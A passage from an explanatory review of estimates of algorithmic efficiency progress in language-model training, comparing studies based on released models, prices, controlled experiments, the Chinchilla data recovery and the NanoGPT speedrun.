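For example, if better methods were equivalent to doubling parameters every 24 months and data every 12 months, they would be equivalent to doubling compute every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues used data from about 231 usable models to compare around 90 versions of the formula, checking how well each predicted the error of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a doubling time for algorithmic efficiency of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That equals a gain of 2.7x per year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x, and people usually round it to 3x.

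The interval depends on the preferred formula being right. When Ho and colleagues combined the ten best versions, the median doubling time hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.6x to 256x a year. A later recalculation with updated data put the range at 1.5x to 64x a year. When they restricted the sample to the 127 models that weren't Transformers, the central estimate was 8.8 months, but the data could no longer rule out zero progress.

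The estimate also warrants caution because extrapolating it from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but no comparison between models in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain. That may be because early researchers never trained models large enough to compare directly with recent ones.

#### Why compute and time are hard to separate

Developers have improved their methods and increased their compute in the same years. Someone looking at the results can see that models got better, but can't easily tell how much each change contributed. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues makes this easy to see, because it uses a simpler formula:

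capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

In their data, the leading models gained about 0.55 capability units a year. Suppose compute grew fivefold a year over the same period. If k is 0.20, the extra compute accounts for 0.32 of those units. The remaining 0.23 come from better methods and data, and are equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3 each year. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.19 units, and the remaining 0.36 are equivalent to multiplying it by about 20. Progress in methods and data looks faster with the lower k because more of the improvement is left to them, and because each unit of improvement would take a larger increase in compute to match.

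To find k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but used the same methods and data. They found only three suitable families, Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and the leading models' b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. Using k from a single family gave 5x for LLaMA, 4x for Llama 2 and 20x for Llama 3.1. Across the three families, the 95% intervals ran from 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

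They also estimated k in other ways. Comparing all models with known compute, whatever their methods, gave a higher k and a gain of only 2.7x a year. This approach tends to underestimate progress because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so it attributes some of the gain from better methods to compute. Estimating the effects of compute and time together in a single regression gave 20x a year, with an interval of 7x to 40x. The 2.7x estimate falls outside that interval, so the interval understates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of statistical method.

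Scher criticises Ho and colleagues for preferring their family-based estimate of 6x to their fixed-level estimate of 10x. They considered the fixed-level method unreliable because it had too little data, but the family-based estimate depends on a slope from 12 models made by one company. Scher is right that neither estimate is well supported. One advantage of the family-based estimate is that it compares models built with the same methods, which is a direct way to measure what compute contributes.

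Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead measured capability by time horizon, using estimates from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. They modelled time horizon as a function of compute and algorithms, and assumed that spending on compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. Because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they concluded that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. On this view, algorithmic progress has no independent yearly rate that would continue if developers stopped buying more chips.

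### Prices as a substitute for compute

Prices are public even when training compute is secret, so some researchers have studied how quickly the price of using a model of a given capability falls. Scher calculated a median fall of 37x a year in the price per token. He also cites an OpenAI estimate of 40x and Epoch AI figures of 9x, 40x and 900x for three levels of capability.

These figures overstate how quickly tasks get cheaper, because newer models often write far more tokens to answer the same question. To account for this, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, which fell by 5x to 10x a year for leading models. They then looked only at open models, which many companies can compete to offer, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They found that efficiency improved by about 3x a year.

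The agreement with the 2024 estimate of 3x is less impressive than it looks, because prices reflect the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as training one with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, but the smaller model costs roughly a ninth as much per token to run. If a developer made the smaller model perform as well as the larger one, prices could fall ninefold with no change in training compute.

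### The range of estimates

The most recent overall estimate is a judgement by Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies. In his 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, he reviewed the published figures and guessed that efficiency improves about tenfold a year once post-training is included. He added that his answer might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Data | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
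| Ho and colleagues, 2024: scaling law with time | About 231 usable language models, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, recalculated) |
| Scher, 2025: fixed level | 2 to 8 record-setters per line | Median 16x, weighted average 57x | 2x to 200x (80%) around his overall guess of 20x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: model families | 12 models to estimate the effect of compute | 6x | 1x to 50x across families |
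| Same study: fixed level | 6 to 12 models per range | Median 10x | Results from 2x to 400x |
| Same study: single regression | Models with known compute | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025: time horizons | Models from 2019 to 2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025: prices | Open models | About 3x | No interval quoted |
| Ho, 2026: judgement | Review of earlier estimates | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

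The figures for Whitfill and colleagues and the recalculated interval for the 2024 study come from Ho's review. The ranges overlap between about 7x and 40x, so the results don't contradict each other, but they don't all measure the same thing. The 2024 study covers only pre-training and measures errors in predicting text. Scher and the 2025 study use benchmarks, which also reflect gains from post-training. Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of running models. Averaging the rows would therefore be a mistake, as would treating a difference between two of them as evidence that progress has accelerated.

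### Developers with different methods

The 2024 formula assigns the same quality of methods to every model published on the same day. In practice, developers' methods differ, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the estimate. Companies usually test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use in the final run. The amounts they choose may therefore depend on how good their methods are, which outsiders can't observe.

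Suppose one developer has excellent methods and trains on one trillion tokens, while a rival with weaker methods needs ten trillion tokens to reach the same error in the same month. A researcher who assumes the two developers' methods are equally good will conclude that ten times as much data makes almost no difference. By that estimate, an old model would need an enormous amount of extra data to match a year's improvement in methods, so the researcher will overestimate the rate of progress.

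The bias goes the other way if the developers with the best methods also use the most data. The researcher then credits the data with gains that came from better methods, and underestimates progress. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible. A company with skilled data engineers may also be good at designing models, but a company that is already ahead has less reason to pay for a larger training run.

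Whitfill simulated the problem with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true growth in data efficiency at 45% a year and varied the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods. The usual analysis gave an average estimate of 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the size of the bias depends on how much developers' methods differ, which he had to assume.

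He also gives a rough indication that the published rate is too high. In experiments that keep the methods fixed, the exponent β, which describes how much extra data help, is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Their rate of progress in data efficiency is q/β, so if β were the only error, the rate would be about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce 3x a year to about 1.13x, because the correction divides the growth rate rather than the yearly multiple.

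The exponent may instead be low because Ho and colleagues usually set E, the error that no amount of data can remove, to zero. Suppose that E is really 1.7, the removable error is 0.4, and β is 0.37. Using ten times as much data cuts the removable error to 0.17 and the total from 2.1 to 1.87. Someone who assumed that E was zero would calculate an exponent of only 0.05, even if developers didn't differ. But the same assumption would make a year of better methods look less effective by about the same proportion, so q would shrink along with β and their ratio would change little. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that including E didn't change the doubling time.

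The factor of nine is weak evidence, and Whitfill calls it a first pass. His main objection doesn't depend on it. Nobody has measured the correlation between developers' methods and their use of compute, so nobody can calculate the size or even the direction of the bias.

Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating for the 2024 estimate. He still thinks efficiency is likely improving by several times a year, because different methods have produced similar rates and individual comparisons support them. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho and his colleagues estimated from this comparison that efficiency had improved by 2x to 5x a year.

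This reply is only partly convincing. Most of the estimates use Epoch AI's compute figures, and Whitfill argues that his criticism applies to almost every attempt to infer progress from released models. If the same bias affects several methods, their agreement doesn't rule it out. The 2025 family-based estimate is less vulnerable to this bias, because Meta's methods were meant to be the same within each family, but it uses very few models.

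Scher's analysis has prompted a similar dispute. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 2025 study, argued that Scher's rates were high mainly because some lines included Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that the developers of these models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, any efficient competitor that later matched them would look like evidence of rapid progress.

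Scher removed both models and repeated the analysis. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the cause, but he still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely. He agreed that 3x a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress. The two disagreed more about how much they could prove from the data than about the likely rate. Shah predicted that by September 2026 it would take about 13x less compute to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier, and Scher predicted 20x less.

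Whitfill suggests two ways to avoid the bias. Researchers could run experiments in which they choose the compute and methods themselves. They could also look for an event that changed how much compute some developers used without affecting the quality of their methods, such as a delayed delivery of chips. The experiments are expensive, and studying such an event would require compute records that developers don't publish.

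### How much of the gain comes from better data

These methods measure whatever improvement is left after accounting for the amount of compute, whether it came from better algorithms or from choosing, cleaning and creating better training data. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their formula can't separate the two.

Beren Millidge argues that better data account for most of the improvement. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 models perform much better than Llama 2 despite having a very similar architecture and training setup. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic data in subjects such as mathematics and programming, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Developers also spend heavily on data. As Ho notes, Surge AI, which sells human-written training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Companies would be unlikely to pay that much for data that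 made little difference.

Steven Byrnes takes a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), though he stresses that he isn't an expert on language models. Apart from the Transformer and a later correction to how developers balance model size and data, he thinks better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

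Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a fall of roughly 600x in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could be the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from running the hardware more efficiently and 8x from better data. Only the algorithms and data would reduce the number of operations, by 40x in total or about 1.7x a year. He chose these numbers to show that his view was plausible, so they don't measure each factor's contribution.

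Cost and FLOP can give different impressions of progress. If a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, its engineers may work hard to get it back to 60%. Byrnes thinks some people in industry would count the recovery as a 1.5x algorithmic gain. He suspects this partly explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put progress at around 4x a year. An outsider who multiplied Amodei's figure by the growth in compute might count the same improvement twice.

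Some evidence also suggests that data does not account for most of the efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study to a few changes in architecture and training, which left only about a factor of three for everything else, including data. But the 2024 study measured only text prediction. A developer who adds thousands of worked mathematics problems to the training data may greatly improve a model's benchmark scores without making it any better at predicting encyclopaedia text.

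Better data could therefore account for little of the 3x estimated from text prediction but much of the higher rates estimated from benchmarks. This would help explain why the benchmark studies tend to find faster progress, although post-training and ordinary error could also explain it.

A direct test would train four models with the same compute, one for each combination of 2022 or 2025 methods (architecture and training) with 2022 or 2025 data. Comparing them would show how much the new methods and the new data each contributed, and whether the new methods worked especially well with the new data. Outsiders would have to use open datasets, because the leading companies' datasets are among their most closely guarded secrets.

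The source of the gain may not matter to someone who only wants to know how much compute a capability will take next year. It matters more to someone asking what would happen if AI systems took over research, since writing better algorithms and collecting expert-written examples need different resources. The source also affects whether the gains are real, because scores can rise faster than usefulness in other work if developers choose data that closely resemble the benchmarks.

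In 2025, Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But with their average value for k, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling the training compute, so their test can't rule out a bias that would noticeably change an estimate covering only a year or two.

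### Distillation and post-training

Distillation can greatly inflate measured efficiency. Ho cites DistilBERT, a compressed language model that kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the training compute. The apparent gain of more than 30x leaves out the compute used to train the original model, which was needed to make DistilBERT.

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled. Including those models and a family of Qwen models lowered the estimate only from 6x to 5x a year. This suggests that distillation doesn't explain most of the measured progress, but the test is weak because developers often don't reveal whether they used distillation. Scher keeps distilled models because a company trying to catch up can usually learn from existing models. That makes sense for his question, but not for estimating how fast the leaders could advance,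 because they have no better model to learn from.

The 2024 study leaves out the benefits of post-training, so it underestimates the total gain in efficiency. The benchmark studies include many of those benefits but usually omit the compute that produced them, which makes progress look too fast. If counting post-training doubled a new model's compute, an apparent 100-fold fall in compute over two years would really be 50-fold, or about 7x a year instead of 10x.

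Scher believes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied. If so, leaving it out would hardly affect his results. He gives Grok 4 as an exception, and the assumption is getting riskier as developers spend more on teaching models to reason.

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer questions. Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with a Qwen3 model released about seven and a half months later, which performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute. If that pace continued, training efficiency would improve about 40x a year. But the newer model wrote so many more tokens that it cost more to use, even though the price per token was similar. Scher thinks this matters little for the most dangerous uses, because even a long answer is cheap compared with what an attacker might spend. Shah replied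 that the extra cost does matter for the harder tasks that businesses now want models to do.

Researchers have only rough estimates of how much post-training improves efficiency. Ho's review puts the gain from early reasoning models at about 10x on science and mathematics tests, but that is the effect of one new technique, not a yearly rate. The main yearly estimate that he knows of is Anthropic's figure of 3x, which the company described as informal and published without an explanation. To check it, outsiders would need to know the post-training compute of many successive models, which developers seldom disclose.

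## Measuring algorithmic efficiency by experiment

Researchers who train their own models can change the method while holding compute fixed, which avoids the main bias in estimates from released models. Machine-learning papers already report thousands of such comparisons, because almost everyone who proposes a method tests it against an older one. But no large dataset of compute-equivalent gains exists, mainly because the published results are hard to compare and often leave out the numbers needed to calculate a gain.

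### Why published experiments are hard to combine

Language-model papers usually report the error in predicting text, which depends on the text used and on the tokenizer, the program that divides it into tokens. A model with an error of 3.3 per token can predict text better than one with an error of 3.0. If the first model's tokens average five characters and the second's average four, their errors per character are 0.66 and 0.75. Other papers report test scores or training time instead.

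Published estimates of a method's efficiency gain can differ even when the method is simple and widely used. One example is rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position in a text for a Transformer. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of 1.7x using the original paper on the method, but measured 1.87x and 1.35x in their own tests on two model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.44x and cite earlier work that found 1.1x to 1.3x. These tests used different data, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to depend on text length as well.

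Many papers also give too little information to convert a result into a compute saving. Suppose a new method lowers the error from 3.25 to 3.20 with the same compute. How much more compute the old method would need to match it depends on how quickly the old method's error falls as compute grows. Assume that 1.9 of the error is irreducible and the rest shrinks as a power of compute. The old method would then need 1.5 times as much compute if the exponent is 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers, but 1.3 times as much if it is 0.154, the exponent from the Chinchilla study.

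A paper could settle this by publishing the old method's results at several levels of compute. The error curve from one long run isn't a good substitute. Towards the end of training, developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each adjustment changes the parameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the ranking of two methods can flip as the learning rate falls.

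Papers about scaling laws should be the best source of such results, since their purpose is to relate error to compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 of them. Only 19 came with analysis code, and only 17 with scores or saved copies of the models. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or FLOP. Among the papers that gave their number of data points, most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 included a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

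These omitted details can change a study's conclusion. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to increase model size faster than training data. The Chinchilla study advised increasing both equally. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to learning-rate settings and to which parameters each team counted.

Untuned baselines are another problem. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each training step, and most developers of language models have used one called AdamW. Papers proposing alternatives have often claimed that their optimizer trains models up to twice as fast. Wen and colleagues found that several of these papers had run AdamW at a learning rate taken from GPT-3. Tuning that setting alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

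Two methods may work best with different settings, so giving both the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) compared two versions of a newer optimizer called Muon. With shared settings, one version seemed to need 1.52x less compute. After Xin tuned both, the saving was 1.03x. Someone who took the first number from a paper would have recorded a very small improvement as a substantial one.

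Researchers also have little reason to publish ideas that didn't work, so a dataset built from papers would overstate how often new ideas succeed. It would probably overstate the size of the gains too, because a method is more likely to be published if luck improved its results.

### Recovering the Chinchilla data

The Chinchilla study shows what can go wrong when researchers publish a formula without the data behind it. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported training more than 400 models and using three methods to work out the best balance between model size and training data, but they didn't release a table of the results. Two of the methods implied about 20 tokens per parameter, while the formula from the third implied about 70. For a model with 70 billion parameters, those ratios give 1.4 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens.

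Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered part of the data from a figure. They converted the figure to a format that stores the position and colour of every dot. Position gave each model's size and training compute, and colour gave its error to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 points, set aside five outliers, and fitted the same kind of formula to the other 240:

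| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit agreed with the other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that the original confidence intervals were far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

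One of the original study's lead researchers later explained that the mistake arose because the team's fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The averages were so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the part of the error due to limited data by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

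Reading values from colours adds some error, so the figure may not have been a good enough source. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 points from a different figure in the Chinchilla paper at the full precision of the file, and again found a wide interval. The central estimate for the model-size exponent was about 0.50, which still supported the advice to increase model size and data equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed that advice. The correction matters more to people who use the constants in other calculations.

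This kind of recovery works only if the researchers plotted every run and saved the figure in a suitable format. It also took two years for anyone to find an error that readers could have checked for immediately with a table of 400 rows.

### Retesting a decade of methods

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran old and new methods themselves, which avoided the problem of combining results from different papers. They first published their study in November 2025 and have since revised it. They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. For each version, they tried at least three learning rates and measured the compute needed to reach an error of 5.3, the lowest level that every version reached.

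Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87x, came from changing the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a stable size. Replacing an older optimizer with AdamW gave 1.67x. A newer activation function, the operation applied within each layer, gave 1.17x. The common schedules for lowering the learning rate differed by less than 5%.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes gave a predicted 21.7x reduction in compute, but the measured reduction was 7.9x. They suggest that an old component may perform worse in a modern network than in its original one because it doesn't fit the other parts. Removing modern components one at a time would then make each look more valuable than it was.

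Gundlach and colleagues measured individual gains for four of the changes since 2017, and these multiply to 3.55x. They estimated the gain from all four together as 1.33x using curves fitted to models of many sizes, but as 2.7x using individual training curves. The second method is closer to how they measured the individual gains, so the shortfall may be smaller than the gap between 3.55x and 1.33x. Multiplying results from separate papers probably does overstate progress, but these experiments leave the amount unclear.

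A gain of 7.9x is far smaller than the 22,000x implied by the 2024 study of released models. Adding rough estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers raises it only to about 76x. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether the gains increased with model size. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million.

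The gap between the two designs widened as the models improved. At an error of 5.3 the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. The changes made to Transformers since 2017 showed no such pattern. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of typical compute for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
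|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352x | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360x | 100% |

The first two changes are scale-dependent and account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The 22,000x figure from released models is about 6.5 times this total. Better data, tokenizers, untested methods or errors in either study could explain the gap. The gap was only about threefold in an earlier version of the work, whose abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gave a total of 6,930x.

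Gundlach and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, the 3.7x gain from rebalancing, using the rounded constants from the original Chinchilla paper. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the same calculation gives about 2.4x. The Transformer would then account for more of the overall gain, but the total would stay the same, because the experiments compared LSTMs with Transformers that already had a good balance of model size and data, and the formula only divides that gain between the two changes. It is also uncertain how many developers ever followed Kaplan's advice.

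### Why the rate depends on the reference method

If one method improves faster than another as compute grows, its measured gain rises even when nobody invents anything. In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, the reducible part of the error falls as C^−0.093 for modern Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute. Setting the two errors equal shows how the compute an LSTM would need, C_L, compares with the Transformer's compute, C_T:

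C_L / C_T ∝ C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C_T^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer kept building mixture-of-experts Transformers to the same design, increasing compute at the historical rate, the gain over LSTMs would rise by about 63% a year. The gain over ordinary Transformers would stay at about 2x, so its yearly growth rate would be zero.

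Both numbers would be correct, but only the second describes what new methods have added for someone who already uses Transformers. A published rate of algorithmic progress is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference method and the amount of compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, someone training models with only 10^16 FLOP would have gained about 20x from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023, less than the 32x they attribute to better hardware over ten years.

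It also becomes hard to say what would have happened if compute had stopped growing in 2017. On this account, developers would have kept the gain that Transformers offered at the time, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at 77x, and added a few small improvements. Estimates based on a fixed yearly rate of progress would predict a much larger gain.

### Extrapolating from small models

The 3,360x figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest training runs used only about 1 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. The Transformer's curve is extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times more compute than those runs used. The LSTM's curve has to be extended much further, to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, where an LSTM is projected to match that Transformer. That is more than 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

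The measured gain also depends on which model's compute budget is fixed, and at what level. If 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP were the LSTM's budget instead of the Transformer's, the published fits would give a gain of about 230x for an early Transformer with a good balance of size and data, compared with about 1,300x in the table above. Raising the Transformer's budget to 10^23 FLOP would roughly double the 1,300x gain.

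The curves fit the measured points very well, with statistical errors of at most 0.001 in the exponents. The bigger worry is that a different setup might have produced different exponents. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues moved the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents up and down by 25% while keeping the error at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. That conclusion is therefore much more reliable than the total.

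A 25% error is plausible because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. A single setting can make a large difference. One small LSTM reached an error of 6.5 with the settings earlier work recommended for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and 5.9 without dropout. If Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM formula holds at this level, the difference is equivalent to about eight times as much compute. They used the better setting, but other improvements could remain undiscovered, especially for larger LSTMs.

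The models also process only 128 tokens at a time. Transformers may have a greater advantage on longer texts, because an LSTM has to compress all the preceding text into a fixed number of values. So the gap at large scale could be wider or narrower than the estimate.

An intermediate test, comparing an LSTM trained with 10^20 FLOP to a modern Transformer trained with 10^18, would be fairly cheap. The fits predict that the two would perform about equally well. Assuming 10% utilisation to allow for the LSTM's slow sequential processing, the LSTM run would take about 280 hours on one H100 and cost around $560 at $2 an hour. Tuning would add to the cost, but the result would extend the LSTM evidence to about 1,000 times more compute.

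### Which methods need large amounts of compute

Before this study, Sanderson and colleagues had tried to sort methods into those that help at every scale and those whose main benefits appear only with more compute. They estimated gains from earlier papers, then tested several methods on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared the number of steps needed to reach a given error:

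| Method | Estimate from papers | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.67x | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.7x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1x | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | – | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 1x | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 4.8x to 7x | 0.52x | 0.96x |

Sanderson and colleagues classed the first three methods as independent of compute. FlashAttention computes attention with less movement of data in memory, so it saves time without reducing FLOP. They classed the last two as dependent on compute. Multi-query attention saves memory when a model generates text, and sparse attention limits each token to referring to some of the earlier ones. They also classed the Transformer (20x to 50x) and mixture-of-experts (7x to 11x) as dependent on compute, based only on earlier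 papers.

The experiments give little support to this division. The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half between the two sizes. The gains from the other two methods rose, but neither exceeded 1x. Some of the numbers also seem wrong. In the larger model, those two methods finished with a lower error than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, compared with 3.542), so under the study's own rule each should have a gain of at least 1x.

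Even without these problems, two models that differ in size by a factor of about two would be too little evidence of a trend. The estimates from papers are also rough. The upper figure for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, which differed in many ways besides mixture-of-experts. The upper figure for the Transformer comes from comparing one model with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined.

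Gundlach and colleagues provide better evidence for the central idea because they tested many sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with size. Their exponents for early and modern Transformers were nearly the same, 0.089 and 0.093, which fits the view that the smaller changes help about equally at every scale. But if the small difference between the exponents is real, the value of those changes would nearly double as compute rises from 10^16 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

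People also disagree about whether researchers need large runs to discover scale-dependent methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025), a summary of the work with Sanderson, argues that companies with a lot of compute have an advantage because such methods can look useless in small tests. Tom Davidson replied that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though few groups could afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that leading companies now call experiments on hundreds of H100s small. The LSTM results partly support Davidson, because the Transformer's advantage was already visible, and growing, in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. But a method that does worse than its predecessor in small models would be much easier to miss.

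### Speed competitions

A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible provides some ready-made experiments. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, competitors use eight H100s to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 until its error on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. The organisers publish the code, time and training curve for every record. The first record was 45 minutes. By early 2026 the time had fallen to 95.2 seconds, a 28-fold improvement, according to *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system that set one of the records.

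These records solve several of the problems described above because the data, target and hardware stay the same and anyone can check a result. A 95-second run costs less than a dollar at $2 per chip-hour, so a researcher could repeat every record and remove its components one by one.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used the records to estimate that efficiency improves by about 1.6x a year when model size and data are fixed. That is close to the 1.58x a year that Gundlach's experiments with colleagues imply for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. But the agreement partly depends on the period chosen. Gundlach treats the starting point as equivalent to GPT-2, so the gain of about 30x covers the seven years from 2019 to 2026. Over only the two years of the competition, the rate would be about 5.5x a year.

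The longer period makes more sense, because competitors were partly applying methods that others had already invented. The second record, for example, came from tuning the learning rate and adding rotary embeddings, which were several years old. Still, the starting program was written in 2024 and wasn't a faithful copy of OpenAI's 2019 work. The two sources also agree less well over the years they share, 2019 to 2023, for which the speedrun rate implies a gain of 6.8x and the earlier experiments imply 2.85x.

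Competitors can also save time without saving FLOP. Aster's record, for example, saved 1.6 seconds through better chip-level code alone. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten records by type of change. Three came from spreading work better across the chips, updating the software and using a shorter number format, which together made training about 1.3x faster. Gundlach attributes only about 1.1x of the improvement over the whole contest to changes that didn't reduce FLOP. Both figures could be right if other changes made the chips less efficient, but AI tools produced the FLOP estimates, so they need checking.

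The contest also rewards tricks that work only for this model and this target. Keller Jordan, who founded it, has said that some of the improvements probably won't work in larger models. Gundlach found only slightly smaller gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that many of the improvements do carry over, though that model is still far smaller than leading models. And because the rules fix the data, the records don't measure gains from better data. Gundlach roughly estimates that including changes in data and how developers used it would raise the rate to 2.2x a year.

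### Controlled comparisons of optimizers

Experiments in optimizer studies from 2025 and 2026 are larger and better tuned, but they cover only one component of training. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and published their code and run records. Their largest run used 193 billion tokens and about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute of the largest run by Gundlach and colleagues.

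After careful tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4x as efficient as AdamW. The advantage of the best ones, including Muon, fell to about 1.1x in the largest model. A formula fitted to 16 of the runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Other studies report different results. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured a gain of 1.55x for Muon, with an interval of 1.49x to 1.63x. That interval reflects how the result changes with the choice of runs, but not the risk that either optimizer was badly tuned. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work on much larger training runs in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the FLOP, a gain of about 1.9x. It also raises the question of whether a better optimizer saves a fixed proportion of compute or changes the scaling exponent,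 which existing results don't settle.

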